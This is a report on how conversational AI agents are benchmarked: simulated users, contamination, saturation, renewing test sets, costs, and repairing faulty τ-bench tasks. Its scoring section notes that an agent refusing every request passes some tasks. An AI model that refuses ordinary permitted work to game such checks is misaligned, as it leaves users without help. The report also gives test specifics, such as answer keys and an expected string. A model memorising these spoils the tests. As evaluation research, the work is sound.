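Using several simulators is the easiest remedy, and it would have exposed the retail reversal. But simulators can share faults. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle users' emotions, two simulators from different companies produced very similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with rankings by people were only 0.82 and 0.70. Agreement between simulators shows that a result doesn't depend on one model, but the result may still not hold for people.

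Scripted users remove random variation but are less realistic. In *UXSim* (2026), ten graduate students rated a rule-based simulated searcher 1.9 out of 5 for human-likeness and one that used a language model 4.1. Scripts remain useful for testing one specific behavior, such as whether an agent asks for a missing order number.

More detailed prompts have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but also hedged too much, and its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator an Indian name and location, which reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. Doing the same for Kenyan participants increased the error by 8.6 points.

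Training a model to act as a user is more promising, but only under some conditions. The four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. MIMESIS-9B, another trained simulator, came last of the six in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. But *ChatBench* (2025) trained its simulator on real conversations from the same setting, in which people answered test questions with an AI's help. Before training, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Afterwards, its results were much closer to people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that trained simulators' ratings matched people's better than those of prompted models, on SimulatorArena's 909 conversations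 about maths tutoring and writing. The failures may come more from using small models in unfamiliar roles than from training itself.

Even with these methods, researchers still need to check the results with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. Researchers would then report whether the agents ranked in the same order.

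How many conversations this takes depends on how close the agents are. If both succeed about 65% of the time and each talks to separate participants, a 15-point lead equals two standard errors with about 80 conversations per agent, while a 5-point lead needs about 730. Using the same tasks for both agents would reduce these numbers somewhat, but a small human study still can't reliably rank agents only a point or two apart.

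## Whether changing a benchmark over time keeps it informative

Even a benchmark with a perfectly realistic simulated user loses value if its tasks stay the same. Contamination lets agents score well on tasks they have already seen, and saturation means the leading agents all score near the maximum. A maintainer needs to know which problem a benchmark has, because new tasks of the same difficulty fix only contamination.

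### How a fixed task bank wears out

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 public Python projects. It isn't conversational, but any public set of tasks could become contaminated in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about what they remembered, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and in its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

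OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the models gained this way. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated tasks lowered the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% in relative terms, and those on a related test, Multi-SWE-bench, by up to 55.9%.

Faulty tasks also made scores less informative. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). An agent that solved every other task in the benchmark would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An agent that solved only the sound tasks would score about 70%,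 so roughly ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

Contamination can also change a ranking. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

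| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last in the experiment, so its original lead can't be trusted. But it isn't necessarily the weakest model, because it could have solved some of the leaked items anyway. It would still come first if it could have earned about 70% of the lost points without the leak.

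An interactive test with a public task bank is exposed to the same problem. The dialogue varies, so an agent can't recite it, but the task and the correct outcome are fixed. An agent that had seen Yusuf Rossi's τ-bench task would know to ask about the thermostat before exchanging the keyboard. In December 2025, HAL, an agent leaderboard at Princeton University, removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) notes that HAL found the leak by analysing its own logs. The leak was in the agent's instructions, so checking the model's training data would have missed it.

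Agents that can search the web can also find answers during a test, so even a benchmark published after an agent's training ended can be contaminated. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer.

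### When the leaders become indistinguishable

The conversational telecom tasks in τ²-Bench are a clear example of saturation. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 at 99.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure saturation. They take the gap between the best score, s₁, and usually the fifth best, s₅, divide it by the gap's standard error, SE, and calculate

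S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

An S near 1 means the leaders' scores are too close to separate. With only the top three telecom scores, the gap is 0.3 points and the standard error under their method is about 4.4 points, so S is roughly 0.995.

The index doesn't distinguish a nearly solved test from one on which every agent is stuck. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, the top three scores are 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%. The index would be above 0.9 for a task bank of any plausible size, even though these agents fail about half the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near a ceiling. Better agents can make a stagnant test useful again, but a maintainer needs to add harder tasks to a saturated one.

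Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on the choice to treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, which gives a 10,000-item test the uncertainty a 100-item test would normally have. Using the actual number of items left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same saturation category, out of five.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. The link with size is partly built into the formula, since larger tests have smaller standard errors. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% of those under two years old to 54.5% of those over five years old, but the index's rise with age wasn't statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. This is weak evidence because only four tests were private, and privacy protects against contamination but doesn't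 stop agents from getting better.

Developers can still use a saturated test to check that a new version of an agent hasn't got worse.

### Three forms of renewal

Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, mainly addresses saturation. A person writes an example that the current model gets wrong, and other people check that the intended answer is right. The developers can then train a stronger model on the collected examples and start another round in which people try to fool the new model. In one dataset built this way, models that scored above 90% on two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds.

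Writing such items gets harder as models improve. Kiela and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten attempts produced a verified error in that dataset's later rounds. The items may also exploit one model's weaknesses, which would make comparisons with other models unfair. For the fourth round, they used two models with different designs to reduce this bias.

Adding new items on a schedule mainly addresses contamination. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests. A model can't have learned a problem published after its training ended, so the problems that are safe to test it on depend on that date. But contest organisers set problems for people and have no reason to make them harder when models improve, so a regularly refreshed test can still saturate.

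Generating items from templates or rules also makes particular answers harder to memorise. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three models could guess missing parts of test items, as a model that had memorised them might. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on existing benchmarks. However, a model trained on thousands of items from the same generator may learn the pattern without acquiring the broader skill.

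Generating new test items helps counter saturation only if the generator can produce harder ones. A program created the telecom tasks by combining small phone faults, but agents still solved nearly all of the tasks.

A variant that takes less work is to alter existing tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats such a test on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suspect the models had become too specialised in the familiar tasks, which is plausible, but some changes may also have made the tasks harder. Giving both versions to people or agents that had seen neither could help settle this.

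| Form of renewal | Against contamination | Against saturation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write items that current models fail | Only while the items are new | Yes, while people can still find failures | Items may be unfair to the model they targeted |
| New items on a schedule | Yes, for models trained earlier | Only if the new items are harder | Difficulty may vary between versions |
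| Items from templates or rules | Yes, for particular answers | Only if the rules allow harder items | Models can learn the pattern |

### Why collecting failures can stop helping

Kiela and colleagues hoped for a virtuous cycle in which people find a model's errors, developers train on them, and the next model is better. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far such a cycle can go. In their basic model, each round has three steps:

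1. Developers train a model that errs on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. Annotators find the cases that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix those errors with the original data and all earlier errors, in equal parts, to make the next round's data.

At the end, the models vote on each answer. The theory assumes that a perfect model exists and that annotators can find every kind of error.

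Suppose ε is 1% and the original data is representative. The first model errs on at most 1% of cases. Its errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can repeat at most 2% of them. It can also err on at most 2% of cases overall. In the third round each part is a third of the data, so the third model can repeat at most 3% of either earlier model's errors. The vote is wrong only where at least two models err together, which happens in at most

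(1% × 2%) + (1% × 3%) + (2% × 3%) = 0.11%

of cases. In general the limit is 11ε², a large improvement when ε is small. When ε is above about 9%, the limit is higher than ε itself and therefore guarantees nothing useful.

More rounds may not bring the error to zero, because persistent errors can be a small share of those found in each round. Suppose each model errs on 0.5% of cases, mostly different ones each time, but the same few cases make up 0.5% of every model's errors. A new model that fails these cases again gets only 0.5% of each earlier set of errors wrong, which is within the 1% it is allowed. The annotators report these cases in every round, but no model has to learn them, and the vote always gets them wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three up, the error can stay at or above ε²/8.

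The phrase "stall after three rounds" needs some qualification. With ε at 1%, the guarantee after three rounds is 0.11% and the proven floor is 0.00125%, which is 88 times lower, so later rounds could still help a good deal. The theorem also shows only that a bad sequence can occur, not that it usually will.

Wrong labels are a more serious practical problem. If annotators label some cases at random, every model keeps failing them, so each round collects them as errors and they come to make up a substantial share of the data. Similarly, OpenAI's audit of a test set found that more than half of the tasks a strong model often failed were faulty. A maintainer who selects conversations because agents fail them should therefore expect to collect many with wrong answer keys.

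The hierarchical design treats the three-round process as a single step. It adds the errors of the first group's vote to the data, runs three more rounds, then repeats this once. The three groups' votes then decide the final answer. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, or about one in a million when ε is 1%, compared with one in ten thousand for ε². Shirali and colleagues prove that the design can't guarantee ε⁴, which is what squaring the error again would give. The design needs nine rounds of annotation in sequence, and another layer would need 27.

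They also simulated the basic design with small models on images and on pairs of sentences. They kept only examples that one model had already classified correctly, so zero error was possible. In 100 runs on images and 50 on sentence pairs, each lasting 20 rounds or more, the average error levelled off above zero. On images, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The simulations involved no human annotators, so they can't show whether people would notice the neglected cases and keep bringing them up.

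The theorem concerns models trained on the collected data, and it defines success as lower error for those models. Dilution doesn't apply when a maintainer refreshes a test set only to compare agents, because nothing is trained on it. The theory is a reason for caution about Dynabench's hoped-for cycle of training and testing, but not a reason to stop replacing old test items.

### Twenty rounds with human annotators

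*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 20 rounds of data collection, when one to three were usual. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote statements that did or didn't follow from it. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements. The researchers then trained a model on each group's data and tested all three on about 980 examples that experts had written without trying to fool a model.

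Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, but by the twentieth round, data written against the changing model was ahead. The model trained on that data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. But on two tests with other passages, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the theory. The error rates were far too high for the 11ε² limit to be informative, and Wallace and colleagues trained one model on all the data collected so far, whereas the theory combines several models by vote. The study does show that stopping after three rounds would have been a mistake, at least for these ten passages. Like the theory, it is about what makes good training data, so it can't show whether a changing test ranks agents well.

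### Comparing scores across versions

Renewing a test set makes old and new scores hard to compare. If model M scores 80% on version 1 of a benchmark and model N scores 70% on version 2 a year later, the ten-point gap may reflect a difference between the versions as well as between the models. Running M on version 2 would allow a direct comparison.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
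| M | 80% | 60% |
| N | Not tested | 70% |

N is ahead by ten points, and the new version is harder. Published scores show similar jumps. When Artificial Analysis revised the index that combines its benchmarks, top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat, though no model had become worse. Smaller revisions can matter less. In an August 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading models and adopted a corrected version of τ³-Banking, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same.

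Removing faulty tasks can also change scores substantially. According to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. An agent that solved 24 of the 26 sound tasks and six of the faulty ones would score 60% on the original version and 92% with the faulty tasks removed.

One remedy is to keep some old tasks in the new version. Suppose version 2 has 300 tasks, 100 of them from version 1. M solved 72 of those 100, and N now solves 80. The maintainer can compare the two models on those tasks without rerunning M, and the paired method described earlier makes the comparison more precise. But the shared tasks have been public for longer, so N is more likely to have been trained on them than on the new ones. If N had been trained on 20 of them, and solved all 20 when it would otherwise have solved 12, contamination would account for its whole eight-point lead.

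The other remedy is to rerun reference models, as in the table. Subtracting M's 20-point drop from every old score would be unreliable, because M may have lost an advantage it had from memorising some of version 1, and the new tasks may be harder for some models than for others. A maintainer should therefore rerun several reference models of different strengths. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses HAL's results for 54 models on nine benchmarks. Nine of the models appear on all nine benchmarks, which makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the model, the benchmark and the surrounding software.

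Reruns can also mislead in N's favour. If the maintainer published version 2 after M's training ended but before N's did, only N could have learned version 2's tasks in training. The safest comparison uses tasks newer than both models, with web access blocked or checked. Keeping shared tasks private also helps, although a company that runs its own model for outside testers still receives their text.

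Using both remedies together gives a rough check for contamination. If M solves the same 72 of the shared tasks when rerun, its 60% on version 2 means that it solved 54% of the 200 new tasks, while N solved 65%. N therefore leads by eight points on the old tasks and eleven on the new ones, so there is no sign that it benefited from having seen the old ones. A much larger lead on the old tasks would be a reason to suspect contamination. With so few tasks, though, a difference of a few points between the two leads could easily be due to chance.

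## What dynamic benchmarks cost to run and maintain

Running a dynamic benchmark means paying for conversations that involve an agent, usually a user simulator and sometimes an LLM judge. People also have to write and check the tasks, and when the tasks or the simulator change, they have to rerun old agents before comparing them with new ones. Published prices mostly cover the conversations, but checking τ-bench's tasks has been harder to get right.

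### Why a conversation costs more than a question

Companies usually charge for a model by the token, both for the text it reads and for the text it writes. An agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds m tokens, then over n exchanges the agent reads

m(1 + 2 + … + n) = mn(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 500 tokens per exchange, that comes to 105,000 tokens over 20 exchanges and 410,000 over 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. A static test that supplies the same 20 exchanges as a finished history and asks for one reply needs only about 10,000. Many companies give a discount on text that the model has recently processed (known as caching), which narrows the gap. But a customer-service agent also rereads the policy and every tool result, and the simulator has its own reading to do.

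Castillo-Bolado and colleagues spent about $7,200 and 142 hours on all their runs of the LTM Benchmark, which puts all its tests into one long conversation. They tested 15 agents in six conditions, which makes at least 90 runs, so the average cost was at most $80 per run. The longest conversations must have cost far more than that, and the isolated tasks far less.

### The price of a reliable score

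HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, published the cost of running each agent once on τ-bench. *TAU-bench Airline* lists costs for the full set of 50 airline tasks, from $0.31 for a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to $180.49 for Claude Opus 4.1. *TAU-bench Retail* lists costs for the full set of 115 retail tasks, from $6.80 for GPT-4o-mini to $1,135.22 for GPT-4.5. These models are old, and the airline figures ignore caching discounts.

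More expensive models didn't reliably score higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved slightly more retail tasks than GPT-4.5 (72.2% against 70.4%) and cost $45.89 to run, about a twenty-fifth as much. Every result on both pages comes from a single run. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs, which would have cost more than $1,400 for Claude Opus 4.1 on the airline tasks.

Recent prices are lower. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many model providers, continuously runs the airline tasks from τ²-Bench to compare those providers. Its *τ²-Bench: Airline* page for 22 October 2026 lists the average cost per task for 148 entries. The next table shows some of those costs multiplied by 50 tasks, then by eight repeats, then by three user simulators.

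| Agent | Cost per task | 50 tasks once | Eight repeats | Eight repeats with each of three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | $2.91 | $146 | $1,164 | $3,492 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.92 | $46 | $368 | $1,104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.58 | $29 | $232 | $696 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.34 | $17 | $136 | $408 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.015 | $0.75 | $6 | $18 |

OpenRouter doesn't say whether its prices include the simulated user, but a cheap simulator would add little. OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs 2.9 cents per task when it plays the agent. It probably costs less as the customer, because the customer doesn't read the policy or the tool results. Even at 2.9 cents, 1,200 conversations would add only $35. A stronger simulator would cost more, and tests that need an LLM judge would have that expense too.

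Cheap agents can also be slow. Running 1,200 conversations with MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs $18, but at an average of 7.7 minutes per task, they would take 154 hours if they ran one after another. GPT-6 Astra averages 2.4 minutes per task and would take 48 hours. Running many conversations at once avoids this delay, as long as the provider allows it.

A company choosing an agent for its customers can easily afford these sums, but an academic group comparing 20 agents may not be able to. Even then, the results may not give a clear ranking. In October, the ten best entries scored between 78.0% and 80.2%, while repeated runs of a single model typically varied by two or three points. Claude Fable 5 was first and GPT-5.1 was fifteenth. By 20 November, according to OpenRouter's current page, GPT-5.1 was first with 80.0%. Differences this small mean very little, since GPT-5.1 was an old model that hadn't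 improved in the meantime.

### Which costs are falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The pattern is similar at OpenRouter's prices, where GPT-5 solves 68.9% of the airline tasks at 66 cents each and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna solves 70.0% at 1.1 cents each.

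But Epoch's estimate is for matching an old score, and people who run benchmarks mostly want to test new agents. GPT-5 cost HAL about 48 cents per airline task in 2025, at medium reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra now costs 58 cents on OpenRouter. The comparison is rough because the two organisations calculate costs differently, but there is no sign of a 13-fold fall. Companies tend to use cheaper computing to offer stronger models that do more work per task.

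The simulator is a better place to save money because it only has to stay as good as it was. But replacing it changes agents' scores, sometimes by different amounts for different agents, so a maintainer who switches to a cheaper simulator has to rerun every agent once to benefit.

Human checking doesn't get cheaper when model prices fall. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every one of τ-bench's 165 original tasks, at $60 an hour, the review would cost $9,900. At GPT-6 Astra's airline price, the same money would pay for about 100 passes through those tasks. If model prices then fell 13-fold, a pass would cost $7 instead of $96, but the review would still cost $9,900. These hours and wages are only illustrative, but a gap like this might tempt a benchmark's designers to run more conversations and check fewer tasks.

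### What faulty tasks did to τ-bench

Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, December 2025) audits every airline and retail task in τ-bench. The researchers work at Amazon, which develops its own models. They estimate that wrong answer keys capped scores at about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out something the agent needed.

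Some of the errors are easy to understand:

- In one retail task, the answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option.
- In an airline task, the key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do.
- Another airline task split a trip into separate bookings, and the key named two of the passengers as Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson.
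- Some simulated users asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file, and the test accepted only one of them.

An agent that followed the policy would fail the first three tasks every time. Repeating them eight times would make its score look precise without making it more accurate.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, rewrote the unclear instructions and tested three agents on the original and revised versions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

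| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. Its original last place could easily have been luck, since there were only 50 tasks and the gap was four to six points. But on the corrected tasks it leads Qwen3 by 20.4 points, or about three standard errors, so the faults in the original tasks had obscured a large difference between the two agents. The clearer instructions made the tasks easier as well as fairer, so some of the rise in scores must come from the lower difficulty. The published results don't separate the two effects.

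Faulty tasks can also make a new method look better than it is. *SABER* introduces a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the user to confirm before the agent changes anything in the database. The safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. On the original tasks, asking for confirmation may have cleared up misunderstandings that the better instructions prevented. Cuadron and colleagues say that the safeguard's gains are "consistently larger" on the corrected benchmark, but they are larger in only four of the paper's six comparisons.

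### Repairing tasks or removing them

HAL removed the 24 airline tasks that it lists as faulty, and its main results now use only the other 26. The faults include wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions, and requested changes that are impossible because the dates have already passed.

GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 51.6% on the original version and 67.7% on the clean one, so it must have passed about a third of its attempts at the faulty tasks. Its rank among 13 agents rose only from fifth to fourth.

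Removing tasks is quick and takes little work, but it leaves a smaller test. For one pass through the tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.2's score is about 7 points with 50 tasks and 9 with 26. Repairing the tasks takes more work but keeps all 50.

Sierra chose to repair its faulty tasks. Its June 2025 update, τ²-Bench, had kept the old airline and retail tasks with their faults. Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026 with more than 75 fixes, according to its code repository. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints and specify what should happen when the user's first choice isn't available. By then the faulty tasks had been in use for 21 months, during which developers reported scores on them.

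Sierra credits many of the fixes to Amazon's audit and others to volunteers, including several from Anthropic. Its announcement includes no before-and-after scores, so Amazon's comparison is the best evidence of how the fixes might have affected results. Sierra didn't simply adopt Amazon's version, though, so the same agents could score somewhat differently on τ³-bench.

Outside help saved Sierra a good deal of work, but it may bias the repairs. A company that studies its own model's failures will notice tasks where the model was wrongly failed, but it has much less reason to look for tasks where the model was wrongly passed. A maintainer who relies on outside reports should also review a random sample of tasks that agents pass.

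Some faults are in the scoring rather than the tasks. One of the airline tasks requires the agent to report how much a customer saved, and the program looks for the string "23553" in the agent's messages. OpenRouter points out that an agent fails if it gives the amount as $23,552.50. The scoring can also pass a bad agent. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that refuses every request passes these tasks. These checks cost little to run because they need no judge, but someone still has to read transcripts to find such errors.

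### Rerunning old agents after a change

Correcting a task makes the old scores on it obsolete. The simplest response is to rerun every agent. At OpenRouter's October prices, running all 148 entries through the airline tasks once would cost about $1,250. Running them eight times with each of three simulators would cost about $30,000. Sierra's *tau3-bench* now has 375 tasks in four domains, so rerunning the whole benchmark would cost several times more.

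Maintainers can often avoid most of this. *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a May 2026 revision of a test in which agents work at a computer's command line, corrected 28 of 89 tasks. Most of the agents that were rerun improved, by up to 12.1% (Terminal-Bench, 2026). If nothing else in the test had changed, a maintainer could have kept the old results for the other 61 tasks and paid for less than a third of a full run. The next release, Terminal-Bench 3.0, introduced version numbers and "result migrations", which presumably let maintainers reuse old results in this way.

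This saving is less reliable for conversational tests, because changing the simulator also makes the results for unchanged tasks out of date. Maintainers can avoid this by using an open model that they store and run themselves as the simulator, though it may imitate a customer less convincingly.

Keeping results current also takes staff. HAL has paused adding new models to its leaderboard while its team works on measuring reliability. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues called the LTM Benchmark a "living benchmark" and planned to replace tests that became trivial with harder ones. At 2024 prices, repeating their full comparison would have cost $7,200 for each new version. Rerunning only a few reference agents would have cost less.

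### Generating tasks from a policy

If people are the expensive part, a program that writes tasks should help. IntellAgent, which Koren and colleagues used for their August 2026 study at IBM, starts with a company's policy and the structure of its database. It then works through the following steps:

1. A language model divides the policy into procedures, such as booking or cancelling a flight, and lists the rules for each.
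2. The program builds a graph in which each rule is a point, and the links show how likely two rules are to matter in the same conversation.
3. It takes a random walk along the links to pick a set of rules for one task.
4. A model writes the user's situation and the behaviour expected of the agent.
5. The program fills in particular customers and reservations and creates a matching database.

The random walk easily produces unusual but plausible combinations of requests, such as changing a passenger's name and asking about compensation for a delay. But the same model writes both the task and the expected behaviour, so if it gets a rule wrong in the first, it can also get it wrong in the second.

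Koren and colleagues found five recurring faults in the expected behaviour for the generated airline tasks: invented steps, failure to collect necessary information, skipped confirmations, mishandled compensation and actions the policy forbids. In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight, but the expected behaviour begins with helping to modify it and asking for a payment method. Human designers made some of the same mistakes in τ-bench, including the compensation error. Automation makes tasks cheaper to write, but they still need to be checked.

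### Checking tasks with a language model

Koren and colleagues propose to automate the checking too. A judge model gives each task two scores from 1 to 10 for consistency. One is for how well the expected behaviour fits the user's request, and the other is for how well it follows the policy. The judge also lists the rules that the user's request would break. The average number of these per task is the measure of complexity. Coverage is the share of the policy's rules that at least three tasks would break:

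coverage = (rules that three or more tasks break) / (all rules in the policy).

They tried the method on the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, with two different judges.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour fits the request (1–10) | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Expected behaviour follows the policy (1–10) | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Rule violations per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
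| Coverage | 0.31 | 0.46 |

These scores are roughly as low as those for task banks that IntellAgent produced with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. It would be surprising if a repaired, hand-written benchmark were that bad, and Koren and colleagues give a good reason to doubt it. The τ³-bench tasks usually state only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judge deducts points for every required step that the description omits. A short but correct answer therefore gets a low score. The two judges also disagree about which kind of consistency is worse.

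Coverage is low partly because the tasks contain so few violations. At 0.38 violations per task, 50 tasks contain only 19, so at most six rules can reach three violations each. The generated airline banks have 100 tasks, and the best banks have 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task, so their rules have far more chances to reach that threshold. A larger bank of similar tasks would score higher on coverage even if the tasks were no better.

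Adding more policy violations doesn't necessarily make a test better. Few customers ask for two forbidden things in one call. Under τ-bench's scoring, an agent can also pass a task by doing nothing if it should simply refuse the request, so a set of tasks with many such requests could give a high score to an agent that never helps anyone.

The evidence for the method comes mostly from generated tasks. Koren and colleagues had five models of different strengths write task banks, assuming that stronger models write better ones. The measures ranked the banks as expected in every comparison for the airline and in 92% of comparisons for the shop. Scores also fell, as they should, when the researchers swapped the expected behaviours between tasks. But a swap is a more obvious mistake than a wrong name or payment card, which made up many of τ-bench's real errors.

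In the only human check, one annotator rated 50 generated tasks. The ratings agreed moderately with the judges', with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.67, and agreed most on the number of violations. With only one annotator, the check could not measure how closely two people would have agreed. None of the 50 tasks came from τ³-bench, so the check also can't show whether the low scores there reflect real faults.

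A more basic limitation is that the judge assigns the consistency scores without access to the database, so it can't detect that a customer who wants to use "the credit card" has two. A better trial would give the judge the original τ-bench tasks, including their databases, and count how many of the faults on HAL's list it finds and how many sound tasks it flags. If it found most of the faults, people could concentrate on checking the flagged tasks and a sample of the rest.

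### Cheaper ways to run a test

The simplest way to save money is to use fewer tasks, but this makes the scores less precise. For an agent that solves 75% of its tasks, one pass through 50 tasks gives a standard error of about 6.1 percentage points. Using 25 tasks halves the cost but raises the standard error by about 40%, to 8.7 points.

Choosing tasks carefully can work better than picking them at random. Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method needed only a fiftieth of MMLU's thousands of questions, but the airline bank is so small that a fiftieth of it is one task. The difficulty estimates the method relies on would also become unreliable when the simulator changes.

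A maintainer can instead drop the tasks that every agent under comparison solves every time. If 20 of 50 tasks qualify, dropping them saves up to 40% of the cost and doesn't change the difference between agents in the number of tasks solved. A later agent may fail one of the dropped tasks, so the maintainer still needs to run the full set occasionally.

Stopping early can save money without any loss of accuracy when the aim is to measure whether an agent succeeds every time. Once an agent fails a task, it can no longer succeed in all eight attempts, so there is no need to finish them. Suppose an agent always solves 60% of the tasks, solves 30% of them half the time and never solves the other 10%. The average number of attempts needed per task is

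0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5,

which is 31% fewer than eight. For GPT-6 Astra, this would cut the bill for eight repeats from $232 to about $160, if attempts cost about the same. The single-attempt score should then come only from the first attempt at each task. Averaging all the attempts would make the agent look worse than it is, because each sequence that stops early ends in a failure.

Ending a single conversation early can also save money. OpenRouter describes a run in which GPT-4o-mini tried to book a flight with payments that didn't add up to the price. The tool rejected the booking, and the agent repeated the identical call dozens of times until it reached the 200-step limit and scored zero. Because the agent rereads the conversation at each step, the last 100 steps cost about three times as much as the first 100. Stopping after ten identical rejections would have given the same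 score at a fraction of the cost. Stopping after fewer would save more but might cut off an agent that was about to recover.

Shi and colleagues' staged evaluation system, DynSTEER, stops runs that a judge expects to fail, so it can end a run that would have succeeded. To estimate how often this happens, a maintainer could let a random tenth of the runs marked for stopping continue and count how many succeed.

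To save money, Castillo-Bolado and colleagues ran every agent once, then spent the rest of their budget on second runs for agents with high or closely matched scores. This makes sense for finding the best agent, since an agent far behind doesn't need a precise score. However, the extra runs should go to every agent in a close group, because repeating only the current leader would leave another agent's unlucky first run uncorrected.
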